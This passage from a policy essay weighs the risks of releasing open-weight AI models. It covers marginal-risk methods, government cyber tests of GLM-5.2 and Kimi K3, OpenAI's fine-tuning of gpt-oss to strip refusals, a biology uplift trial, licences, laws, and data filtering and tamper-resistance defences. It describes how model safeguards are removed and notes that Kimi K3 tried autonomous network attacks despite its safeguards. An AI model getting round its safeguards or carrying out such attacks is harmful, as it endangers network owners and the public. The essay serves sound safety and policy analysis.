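The protection must be worth more than lawful users lose. If it is worth $20,000, the control is worthwhile only if the average downloader loses less than two cents. At $200 million, the average loss need only be below $200. This table shows when the control is worthwhile if the average loss is $50, or about $50 million in total.

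| Loss per success | Misusers stopped by use controls | Misusers with a substitute | Successes averted by blocking release | Harm averted | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 80% | 90% | 0.002 | $20,000 | Release |
| $10 million | None | None | 0.1 | $1 million | Release |
| $100 billion | 80% | 90% | 0.002 | $200 million | Block |
| $100 billion | 98% | 90% | 0.0002 | $20 million | Release |
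| $100 billion | 80% | 99% | 0.0002 | $20 million | Release |

With these numbers, the people who want to restrict only harmful use are right about ordinary crime by a wide margin. For a harm the size of a fraud, releasing the model is better even if use controls stop nobody and no misuser has a substitute. For a catastrophe, the answer depends on how well use controls work and how many substitutes there are. With the original percentages, restricting release becomes the better choice when the loss per successful misuse reaches $25 billion.

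People who call a ban pointless tend to forget that substitutes reduce the losses from a ban as well as its benefits. If 99% of misusers could get something just as good, most programmers probably could too, and blocking the release would cost them less. If the programmers' total loss fell from $50 million to $5 million, blocking would again be the better choice in the last row. Abundant substitutes favour release only if they help misusers more than they help everyone else, or if the control is expensive to enforce.

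The calculation also assumes the same chance of success for a fraud and an epidemic, though an epidemic is surely much harder to cause. If the chance were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1%, blocking the release would avert only $200,000 of harm in the third row. The figures for harm averted are probably too high as well, because the misusers who get past use controls are probably the most determined and therefore the most likely to find a substitute. The figures for lawful users may be too low, because they omit lower prices for people who never download the model and any attacks that defenders use it to prevent. If defenders used the model to prevent as many catastrophes as misusers caused with it, blocking its release would provide no net protection.

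Nobody knows these numbers for a real model, so supporters and critics often disagree about what to do without them. Buytaert, on dri.es, would allow release by default. He would let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the model would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. Amodei thinks developers should have to test models for such evidence before release instead of assuming an answer. In July 2026 Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had become that dangerous, but he thought one eventually would.

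## How much harm a release adds

Buytaert's test for blocking a release depends on what people can already do without the model. The extra harm that a release makes possible is called its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to assess this risk one type of misuse at a time.

### Six steps

Their method has six steps. For phishing emails, which trick people into giving away a password, they would go roughly like this:

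1. Name the misuse, the people likely to attempt it and the resources they have. A lone fraudster works differently from a government's hackers.
2. Find out how much of it happens without open models. Criminals wrote phishing emails long before AI could.
3. Find out what already protects people. Email filters catch many phishing messages, whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Look for evidence that open models make things worse, given those risks and defences.
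5. Ask how easily the defences could improve. Open models might help people build better filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast the cost of running a model will fall.

The fourth step needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. A release might add a lot of harm compared with a search engine but little compared with a hosted model whose safeguards often fail. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warned against assuming that closed models are safe.

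They checked seven earlier studies, each of a different misuse, against these steps and found six of them incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons had no evidence for the fourth step. The one on biological weapons had shown that an open model could give accurate information about germs capable of causing a pandemic, but people could already find such information online. Because of these gaps, the studies had not shown how much harm open models added. The gaps did not prove the studies wrong or show that open models added little harm.

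Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method themselves and judged that, as of early 2024, open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws but considerably to the problem of sexual images made without consent. The first judgement is now out of date. They also acknowledged that the method covers only known dangers and does not weigh the harm of a release against its benefits.

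### Many small additions

The main objection to judging each release by the risk it adds is that many small additions can make a large one. Suppose each new open model raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous weapon by 5% compared with the previous model. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but fifteen such releases more than double the chance. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called this a "boiling frog" scenario. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss models, similarly warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any one of them being a clear step up.

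When two companies are about to release equally strong models, each can argue that its own release adds no harm because the other model will be available anyway, even if the two releases together add a great deal.

One reply is that defences improve too. For example, if companies that make DNA to order learn to spot dangerous sequences, the same model becomes less useful to an attacker. The 2025 report accepted that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. By Amodei's reasoning, this is more plausible for software than for biology.

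Another reply is to keep the comparison but add a fixed limit. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) do this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which develops the GLM models. They accept that small increases add up, and they want developers to regularly review the threshold for release. That threshold depends on what a well-resourced attacker could make the model do by altering it, who could use it and in what settings, and how much harm society could absorb. A model could therefore be too dangerous to release even if it was only slightly better than its rivals.

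A limit of this kind answers the objection only if someone sets it early enough. By the time the total reaches the limit, the earlier models are already public, and blocking one more small addition doesn't remove them. The objection is a good reason to watch the total, but a weaker one for blocking a particular model that adds little to what people can already download.

### How far open models trail closed ones

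The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that leading open-weight models perform about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

One of the institute's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and cryptography. The easiest tasks need some technical background, and the hardest would normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February.

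The other kind was a simulated attack on a whole network. In the main example, a model has to complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

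*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6. In overall ability, which included software, science and mathematics, GLM-5.2 resembled OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it.

The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 real flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never wrote an attack that would let an intruder run any code they liked. The best closed models did so for 20 of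 the flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of basic security knowledge. Moonshot has since released the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro, so these results probably understate the abilities of the models people can now download.

Because of the gap, a leading open release mostly adds freedom from supervision to what closed models already offer. AISI therefore treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. An open model can also be cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

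A release adds much harm beyond what existing open models already allow only if the new model is better than they are. Raschka estimates that Ergo is about three months behind Kimi, so an attacker who couldn't get Ergo could download a stronger model. Ergo's release therefore probably added little harm, and Kimi's probably added more.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models OpenAI released in August 2025. They assumed the attacker had expert knowledge and millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none. They then trained one version on specialist biology questions and web searches, and another on 264 puzzles from hacking contests.

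The biology version of gpt-oss scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and about the same on average across four outside tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help to create known threats. The biology version generally scored higher than the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3, but often only slightly. On the outside tests it beat DeepSeek R1 by about three to five percentage points. The released version had an even smaller lead. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that on most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level.

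The hacking version barely improved. Without hints it failed to break into any of five simulated networks, and so did o3.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, gpt-oss, and not the other open models they compared it with. This probably exaggerated gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little harm. But most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, a better method might have drawn more capability from the model, and OpenAI was evaluating its own product.

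The results also go out of date quickly. Less than a year after gpt-oss failed on all five of OpenAI's networks, Kimi K3 completed AISI's. The networks were different, so the comparison doesn't measure progress exactly, but a reassuring test result from August 2025 can't be used to judge the models of late 2026.

### Sexual images

Open models have played a well-documented part in the spread of sexual images of real people made without their consent. But people had long made such images with Photoshop before these models existed, and by 2020 users of one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with earlier AI methods.

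Kapoor and colleagues describe how a user can fine-tune an open image model to produce sexual images of a particular person, then share the altered model so that people with no technical skill can use it. Many of these models run on a laptop or even a phone, where no provider can block such requests. Kapoor and colleagues cite several real incidents and conclude that the marginal risk of these models was considerable.

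Child sexual abuse material raises the same problem. Kapoor and colleagues warn that AI-generated images could also overwhelm law enforcement. Investigators may have to work out whether an image shows a real child who needs help.

The total amount of harm is harder to establish. Bengio and colleagues write that the use of AI to make sexual images without consent is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe it is. Their statement covers AI in general, so it doesn't show what share of the harm comes from open models.

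A new release may add little harm even if past releases caused a lot. Older image models remain in circulation, so blocking a new one of similar quality would prevent few sexual images. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally no longer feasible to stop such models from spreading, and favoured action against versions tailored to sexual images and against the distribution of the images themselves. A new model would add more harm if it made the images noticeably more realistic or easier to produce.

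### Cyberattacks

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate the search for software flaws. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues reported growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in real attacks. That evidence comes largely from AI companies, which can most easily see misuse of models they host. The companies have no records of how people use private copies, so the shortage of reported cases involving open models is only weak evidence that attackers rarely use them.

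After testing Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The simulated network had a deliberately planted route for the attack, no defensive software and no staff watching for intruders, so a well-run company should be considerably harder to break into, though a small firm that seldom updates its software may not be.

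Open models also help defenders, as they did when Hugging Face contained its intrusion. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that the risk was low because they assumed defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers. This can remain true while the best closed models stay ahead of open ones and defenders have access to the closed models, but if the lead is short, defenders have little time to fix the vulnerabilities those models find. Developers can give them slightly more time. According to Tse and colleagues, for example, Z.ai let vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 before it published the weights.

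Releasing a model that surpasses every earlier open model plausibly adds substantial harm from cyberattacks, at least until defenders catch up, but nobody has measured how much.

### Biology

Models do very well on written tests of biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they now outperform experts with PhDs at troubleshooting laboratory work. But making a virus also requires hands-on work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do such work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

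Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had spent no more than two weeks doing the relevant kinds of laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have access to the internet only. The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them written procedures. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The assessors did not know who had used AI.

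| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the three tasks together could easily be due to chance, and the difference for growing cells narrowly missed statistical significance. But the AI group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

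So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. At the lower rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence that there was no effect. It also did not test whether AI helps people obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project.

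The trial cannot show what newer models would do. The models of 2025 often got DNA sequences wrong, but Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make fewer such errors. They caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

The trial also didn't test open-weight models, only hosted ones. Their providers had turned off the safety filters, so participants had something like a private copy. But nobody had fine-tuned the models for the tasks, as a determined attacker with the weights could. Because the trial compared AI with no AI, it measured what AI adds to the internet. To measure what a release adds, researchers would have to compare people using the new open model with people using older open models, or hosted ones with their safeguards on.

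Open models have since passed the ones in the trial. If CAISI is right that GLM-5.2 is about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, anyone can now download a stronger model than most participants used. However, CAISI's score did not measure help with laboratory work. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Someone running an equally capable model privately could remove or avoid such safeguards.

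### Where a release adds most

The harm a release adds thus depends on both the kind of misuse and the open models people already have.

| Misuse | Model no better than existing open ones | Model clearly ahead of them |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people and child abuse material | Little | Possibly much, if images become more realistic or easier to make |
| Cyberattacks | Little, unless it is much cheaper or easier to run | Plausibly much, mainly for poorly defended organisations |
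| Biological weapons | Probably little | Unknown |

The uncertainty about biology is the most serious because the possible loss is so large. A larger trial with current open models would reduce that uncertainty, provided the comparison group could use the models already available.

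## Restricting use after the weights are public

Amazon attached an acceptable-use policy to Ergo, and within a day people were sharing versions of the model that violated the policy. Nobody can recall those copies. A developer or a government can still try to limit how people use them through a licence, a law, limits built into the weights, or control over other things users need, such as computers and laboratory materials.

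### Licences

A licence is permission to do something that the owner of a right could otherwise forbid, usually with conditions. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) proposed using those conditions to control what people do with AI. At the time, a developer worried about misuse could hold a model back, as OpenAI did at first with the full version of its language model GPT-2, or let people use it for anything. Ethical guidelines had no legal force and legislation took years, but any developer could write a licence straight away and sue people who broke its conditions.

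The Responsible AI Licences that grew out of this idea add a list of forbidden uses to the usual terms. The one for BLOOM, a language model that an international group of researchers released in 2022, forbids obvious wrongs such as exploiting children, but also some lawful work, including giving medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes the model on must pass on the restrictions too. Meta's licence for Llama includes an acceptable-use policy that forbids military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military purposes. Meta called this unauthorised but could not take the model back.

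Contractor and colleagues point out that to enforce a licence, the owner has to detect a breach and then sue, either for breaking a contract or for infringing a right such as copyright. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, whereas copyright binds everyone, including a stranger who got the file from a friend and never saw the terms. Released weights pass from person to person, so a use restriction can reliably bind later recipients only if copyright protects the weights.

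Copyright may not protect model weights. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that copyright requires a human author. They think weights are less likely to qualify than source code, though no court has settled the question. A developer could reply that its staff chose the data, the design and the training method, but the staff did not choose the values of the weights themselves.

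Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, and American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Making people click "I accept" before they download the weights helps, but it binds only the person who clicks. A developer that wins in court can usually recover only its own losses, and Meta may have none if a stranger uses Llama to defraud a pensioner.

Most popular models carry no such restrictions. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which allow almost any use. Only 21.2% came with a use policy. Most of those had a custom licence like Llama's, and the rest were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up another 19.2% of the sample, but the models' own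 pages don't mention it. Most Qwen models also carry the Apache licence, which sets no conditions on use, so a court might well ignore the policy.

Tse and colleagues report that when people alter a model and upload the result, the new version does not reliably keep the original limits on use.

Licences probably work best on companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect. A bank that builds a product on Llama will read the terms, and it may drop a plan that breaches them even if the plan is legal. Someone willing to commit fraud has little reason to worry about breach of contract. Chae and colleagues propose licences written specifically for weights that include standard use policies. These would give users clearer notice, but the developer still could not see what happens on a private computer.

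### Laws on conduct and laws on tools

Criminal law applies even to people who never agreed to any terms. Someone who uses Ergo to steal money commits the same offence as someone who uses a telephone, regardless of who owns the copyright. Anonymous and foreign offenders are hard to catch, so legislators sometimes also act against the tools that offenders need.

The European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" systems since 2 December 2026. The Act forbids companies to market, put into service or use any AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexual images of an identifiable person without explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A parallel clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

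According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the deal behind the ban covers both apps that advertise this purpose and companies that put a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards.

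The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a model made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Britain already had a broader law on hacking tools. The Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to make or supply a program intending it to be used to break into computers, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way.

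These laws combine restrictions on spread and on use in different ways.

| Law | Making the tool | Having it | Supplying it | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law against hacking | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| British law on hacking tools | Banned if meant for crime | Banned if obtained for crime | Banned if the supplier intends a crime or believes one is likely | Left to other offences |
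| British bill on child abuse image models | Banned | Banned | Banned | Left to other offences |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

The British offences define a tool by its use but mostly restrict its creation and spread. Someone who had such an image model and never ran it would still break the proposed law. The EU ban restricts both spread and use.

A law of this kind can leave general-purpose models alone. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, has many innocent uses, but a version trained to produce abuse images has none. The words "made or adapted" mean that the law applies only once someone has narrowed the model to that harmful purpose. The approach is less useful against hacking, because a copy of Ergo with its refusals removed is still a general programming model that honest security testers also want. Prosecutors applying the hacking-tools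 law must consider whether a program is widely used for legitimate purposes, a requirement that would presumably protect the developer of a model like Ergo.

A ban on possession can also hinder people trying to prevent abuse. Developers and child-protection groups need to check whether a model can produce abuse images, but doing so might break the law. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting approved testers carry out these checks.

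It is less clear how far the EU ban applies to open weights. The AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs other components, such as a user interface. A developer that uploads only weights could therefore argue that it has not put a system on the market, though a company that builds the model into an app clearly has. If regulators rejected that argument, they would have to decide which safeguards are adequate for a file that anyone can alter. Safe prompt design and abuse detection are usually added outside the model, so a person running a private copy can leave them out. A strict standard would prevent the release of any capable image model, while a lenient one would require safeguards only at the time of upload, even though users could remove them afterwards.

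The ban may also not cover private users, because the AI Act generally places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. National criminal law therefore has to deal with a teenager who makes such images at home. A separate EU directive requires member states to make it a crime, by June 2027, to publish sexual deepfakes without consent when this is likely to cause serious harm.

Enforcement is difficult even against websites. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites known for this kind of material. They found 50 members in the images or otherwise associated with them, 46 of them women. They write that most of the harm comes from small sites, often outside the EU. They want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, as well as "gateway" pages that show a politician's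 biography next to a link to a nudification tool.

### Filtering the training data

Somebody has to enforce a licence or a law, whereas a safeguard in the weights comes with every copy and works without anyone watching the user. But it lasts only until someone removes it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of altered models on Hugging Face with the safeguards deliberately removed. Researchers have therefore looked for safeguards that are harder to remove, and the most promising approach so far is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

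In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological weapons. The filter kept any document containing fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which covered more than 90% of documents, and flagged the rest. In an optional second check, a small AI model read the flagged documents and judged whether they were really about dangerous biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second check and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

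The filtered models did no better than guessing on fill-in-the-blank biology questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing material, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, on about 300 million tokens of text. That was more than ten times what safeguards added after the original training could withstand. Further training on harmless text also broke some of those other safeguards, but it left the filtered models as ignorant as before.

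Filtering appears to work better as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. They removed individual words and phrases rather than whole documents, because a model can learn from a few sentences in a text about something else. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from fragments in English documents. A model trained on unfiltered text could match the largest filtered model at predicting medical writing with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. It needed about one-thirtieth to match a model trained with whole documents removed. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than the unfiltered ones, which is surprising because a model might be expected to need some knowledge of a subject to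 recognise what to refuse.

The latest results are less encouraging about how long the effect lasts. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn patterns in proteins instead of sentences. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually release the weights. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the filtered ones improved only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but nearly as much for other proteins.

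Further training on the missing data restored almost all of the lost ability. The computing cost rose with model size but was at most about $80, even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

These estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model. For a novice, getting the data and skills may be harder than finding the money. The largest open models are also much bigger than those in these experiments. Ergo has about 160 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so the same amount of training would cost several thousand dollars if the cost rose in proportion. That would deter a prankster but not an organised group, and one successful group could upload its version for everyone else.

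A filtered model can also use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. An additional safeguard prevented this, but nothing they tried withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. The weakness is limited, since a person who has found the right passage could read it without a model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) add in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that experts search for information in their own field better than novices do, so a model that knows nothing about a subject may also search badly. Nobody had tested this in large models.

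According to Casper and colleagues, filtering works best when developers remove an entire scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as rudeness. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective. In computer security, attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so it is unclear whether a developer could remove the attackers' skills and keep the defenders'.

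Filtering restricts every user. A student of infectious disease who downloads a filtered model loses access to the same knowledge that a terrorist does, whereas a host can give a verified scientist answers that it refuses to others. One experimental approach trains a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one part of it. The developer can then remove that part before release and keep the complete model for trusted users. This restricts the spread of only part of the weights and lets the rest be released freely. Researchers have tried it only on small models.

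### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also train a finished model to keep its safeguards when someone tries to remove them. The inventors of such methods often report that the safeguards withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues write that when other researchers test these methods, the best last only several hundred training steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

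*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from a team mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presents a newer method called PATCHER. The developer simulates a long attack on the model and records how it changes the weights. The developer then trains the model to give safe answers even with those changes applied, and repeats the process with a new attack. Reusing each simulated attack for many rounds of training reduces the computation needed, which makes it practical to prepare for stronger attacks.

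The main tests of PATCHER used a model of 1.5 billion weights. After an attack with one set of harmful training data, the PATCHER model complied with 18% of the harmful requests in a standard test, compared with 56% for a model that had only ordinary safety training. Three earlier defences did no better than the ordinary training. After an attack with another set of harmful data, the PATCHER model complied with 71% of the requests, compared with 76% for the ordinary one. So the method can make an attack much less effective, but the benefit depends heavily on the attacker's choice of data, which the developer cannot control.

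Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them laborious. A safeguard that costs $100 to remove still stops people who lack the skill or patience to do so. It also prevents accidents, such as a model giving a curious teenager dangerous instructions he did not ask for. Such a safeguard may be well worth having, but it gives little reason to release a model that would be too dangerous without it.

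### Platforms, computers and DNA

Someone who wants to misuse a model nearly always needs more than its weights. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) trace harm from AI through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Society can intervene at the last three stages without changing who has the model. For example, a criminal who wants to use AI-written emails to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets also needs the staff's contact details, an employee who falls for the message and a buyer for what he steals. The company can hide the contact details, train its staff and let only a few people open the most sensitive files.

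Download platforms are one such point of control. A platform that removes a model restricts its spread, but after a release this can also limit use by keeping harmful adaptations from people who couldn't make their own. Tse and colleagues see platforms and the companies that run models for others as the main remaining places for customer checks and monitoring.

Platforms have trouble finding the models they want to remove. Hugging Face hosts too many models to test each one, and a harmful version may have a harmless-sounding name. Researchers have developed ways to tell from a model's weights which earlier model it was made from. These methods could help platforms trace altered copies, though a determined person can defeat them.

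Removal also tends to move models elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from the companies that process its payments. By July, 404 Media had found that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. The episode also shows that payment companies have power over a commercial site. Shultz and colleagues want to give payment companies, app stores, web hosts and domain registrars a legal duty to check whom they serve. That would hurt businesses that sell nudification, but it would not stop a man from running a free model on his own laptop.

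Cloud companies can impose restrictions on people who need more computing power than a laptop has, because anyone who rents a large machine has to pay and usually has to identify themselves. But a company that only rents out chips usually doesn't know what its customers are computing, and hospitals and banks value that privacy.

Cloud companies would struggle to spot small jobs even if they looked. Restoring the largest protein model took at most 20 hours on a single chip, an ordinary job for a university laboratory. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train very large models. Such a rule could expose someone building a powerful new model, but the reporting duty would not cover someone who only runs a downloaded one. Refusing service also wouldn't stop people who own their machines or rent them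 in another country.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes moving the control into the chips themselves. It compares weights to encryption software, which governments found very hard to contain, rather than to uranium centrifuges, which are large, rare physical objects. Chips are also physical objects, so governments can inspect them. To prevent political abuse, several parties would have to agree before anyone activated a restriction, and the powers would expire unless legislators renewed them. However, millions of chips without such controls are already in use, and a chip can't distinguish an attacker's calculation from a hospital's any better than a cloud company can. The paper also proposes holding commercial distributors of open-weight models responsible for foreseeable harm. That gives those companies a reason to be careful, but it doesn't affect people who share altered versions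 anonymously and for free.

Physical materials are easier to control. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs actual DNA, and most laboratories order theirs from specialist suppliers. A supplier can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and ask the customer to explain a match. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen both orders and customers. Screening works the same way whether the customer got help from a private copy of Kimi, a hosted model or a textbook, and it delays only the few honest researchers who order something on the list. Petropoulos and colleagues want more rigorous screening for this reason, and Tse and colleagues mention mandatory checks as a way to make society more resilient.

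Screening misses laboratories that make their own DNA and customers of suppliers that don't take part. AI can also weaken it. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software failed to recognise them. The team and the software's makers then updated the software, which caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to work. Suppliers will have to keep updating their software as open protein-design models improve.

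An attack on a computer network needs no such delivery, so no supplier can stop it by refusing an order. The nearest equivalent is for potential victims to defend themselves. Bernardi and colleagues suggest better intruder detection, systems for sharing warnings, and spare equipment to keep essential services running during repairs. These measures work against any attacker, including one abroad with a private copy of the model, but each organisation must adopt them itself, and the small firms that open models most endanger are often the last to do so.

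## Restricting the spread of weights

A government that doubts it can control what people do with a dangerous model can try to keep the weights from reaching them. Before the weights are first uploaded, only the developer has to comply. Afterwards, the government needs help from hosting sites, companies and strangers in other countries, many of whom have no reason to cooperate.

### From staged release to import bans

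| Control | Who must obey | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | The developer | Before each wider stage |
| Gated download | The developer, then everyone it approves | At each download, and for as long as recipients hold the file |
| Licence to publish | The developer | Before upload, when officials decide |
| Export control | Anyone who would send the weights abroad or give them to a foreigner | Before each transfer |
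| Outright ban | The developer and anyone else who might upload the weights | Before upload, with no way to get permission |
| Takedown | Hosting sites | After upload |
| Import or procurement ban | Companies or public bodies in one country | When they try to obtain or buy the model |

In a staged release, a developer starts with a weak version or a small group of users and widens access as it learns more. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. It published a version with 124 million weights in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent graduates of Brown University had rebuilt the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing and published their copy.

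Developers can stage or gate a release voluntarily, or a government can require them to. A licence to publish always involves officials, who examine the model and may let the developer upload it if the evidence of safety is good enough. An outright ban would prohibit the upload regardless of the evidence.

Import and procurement bans mostly protect a country's own institutions. In February 2025, Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices. This keeps the app off officials' phones but doesn't stop a criminal from downloading DeepSeek's weights at home. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes proposals in the United States to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

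### What Washington considered in 2024

The US government reviewed most of these options in 2024, when President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the White House, what to do about open weights. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* considers three approaches: restricting the weights of some models, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, or leaving open models alone and perhaps subsidising them.

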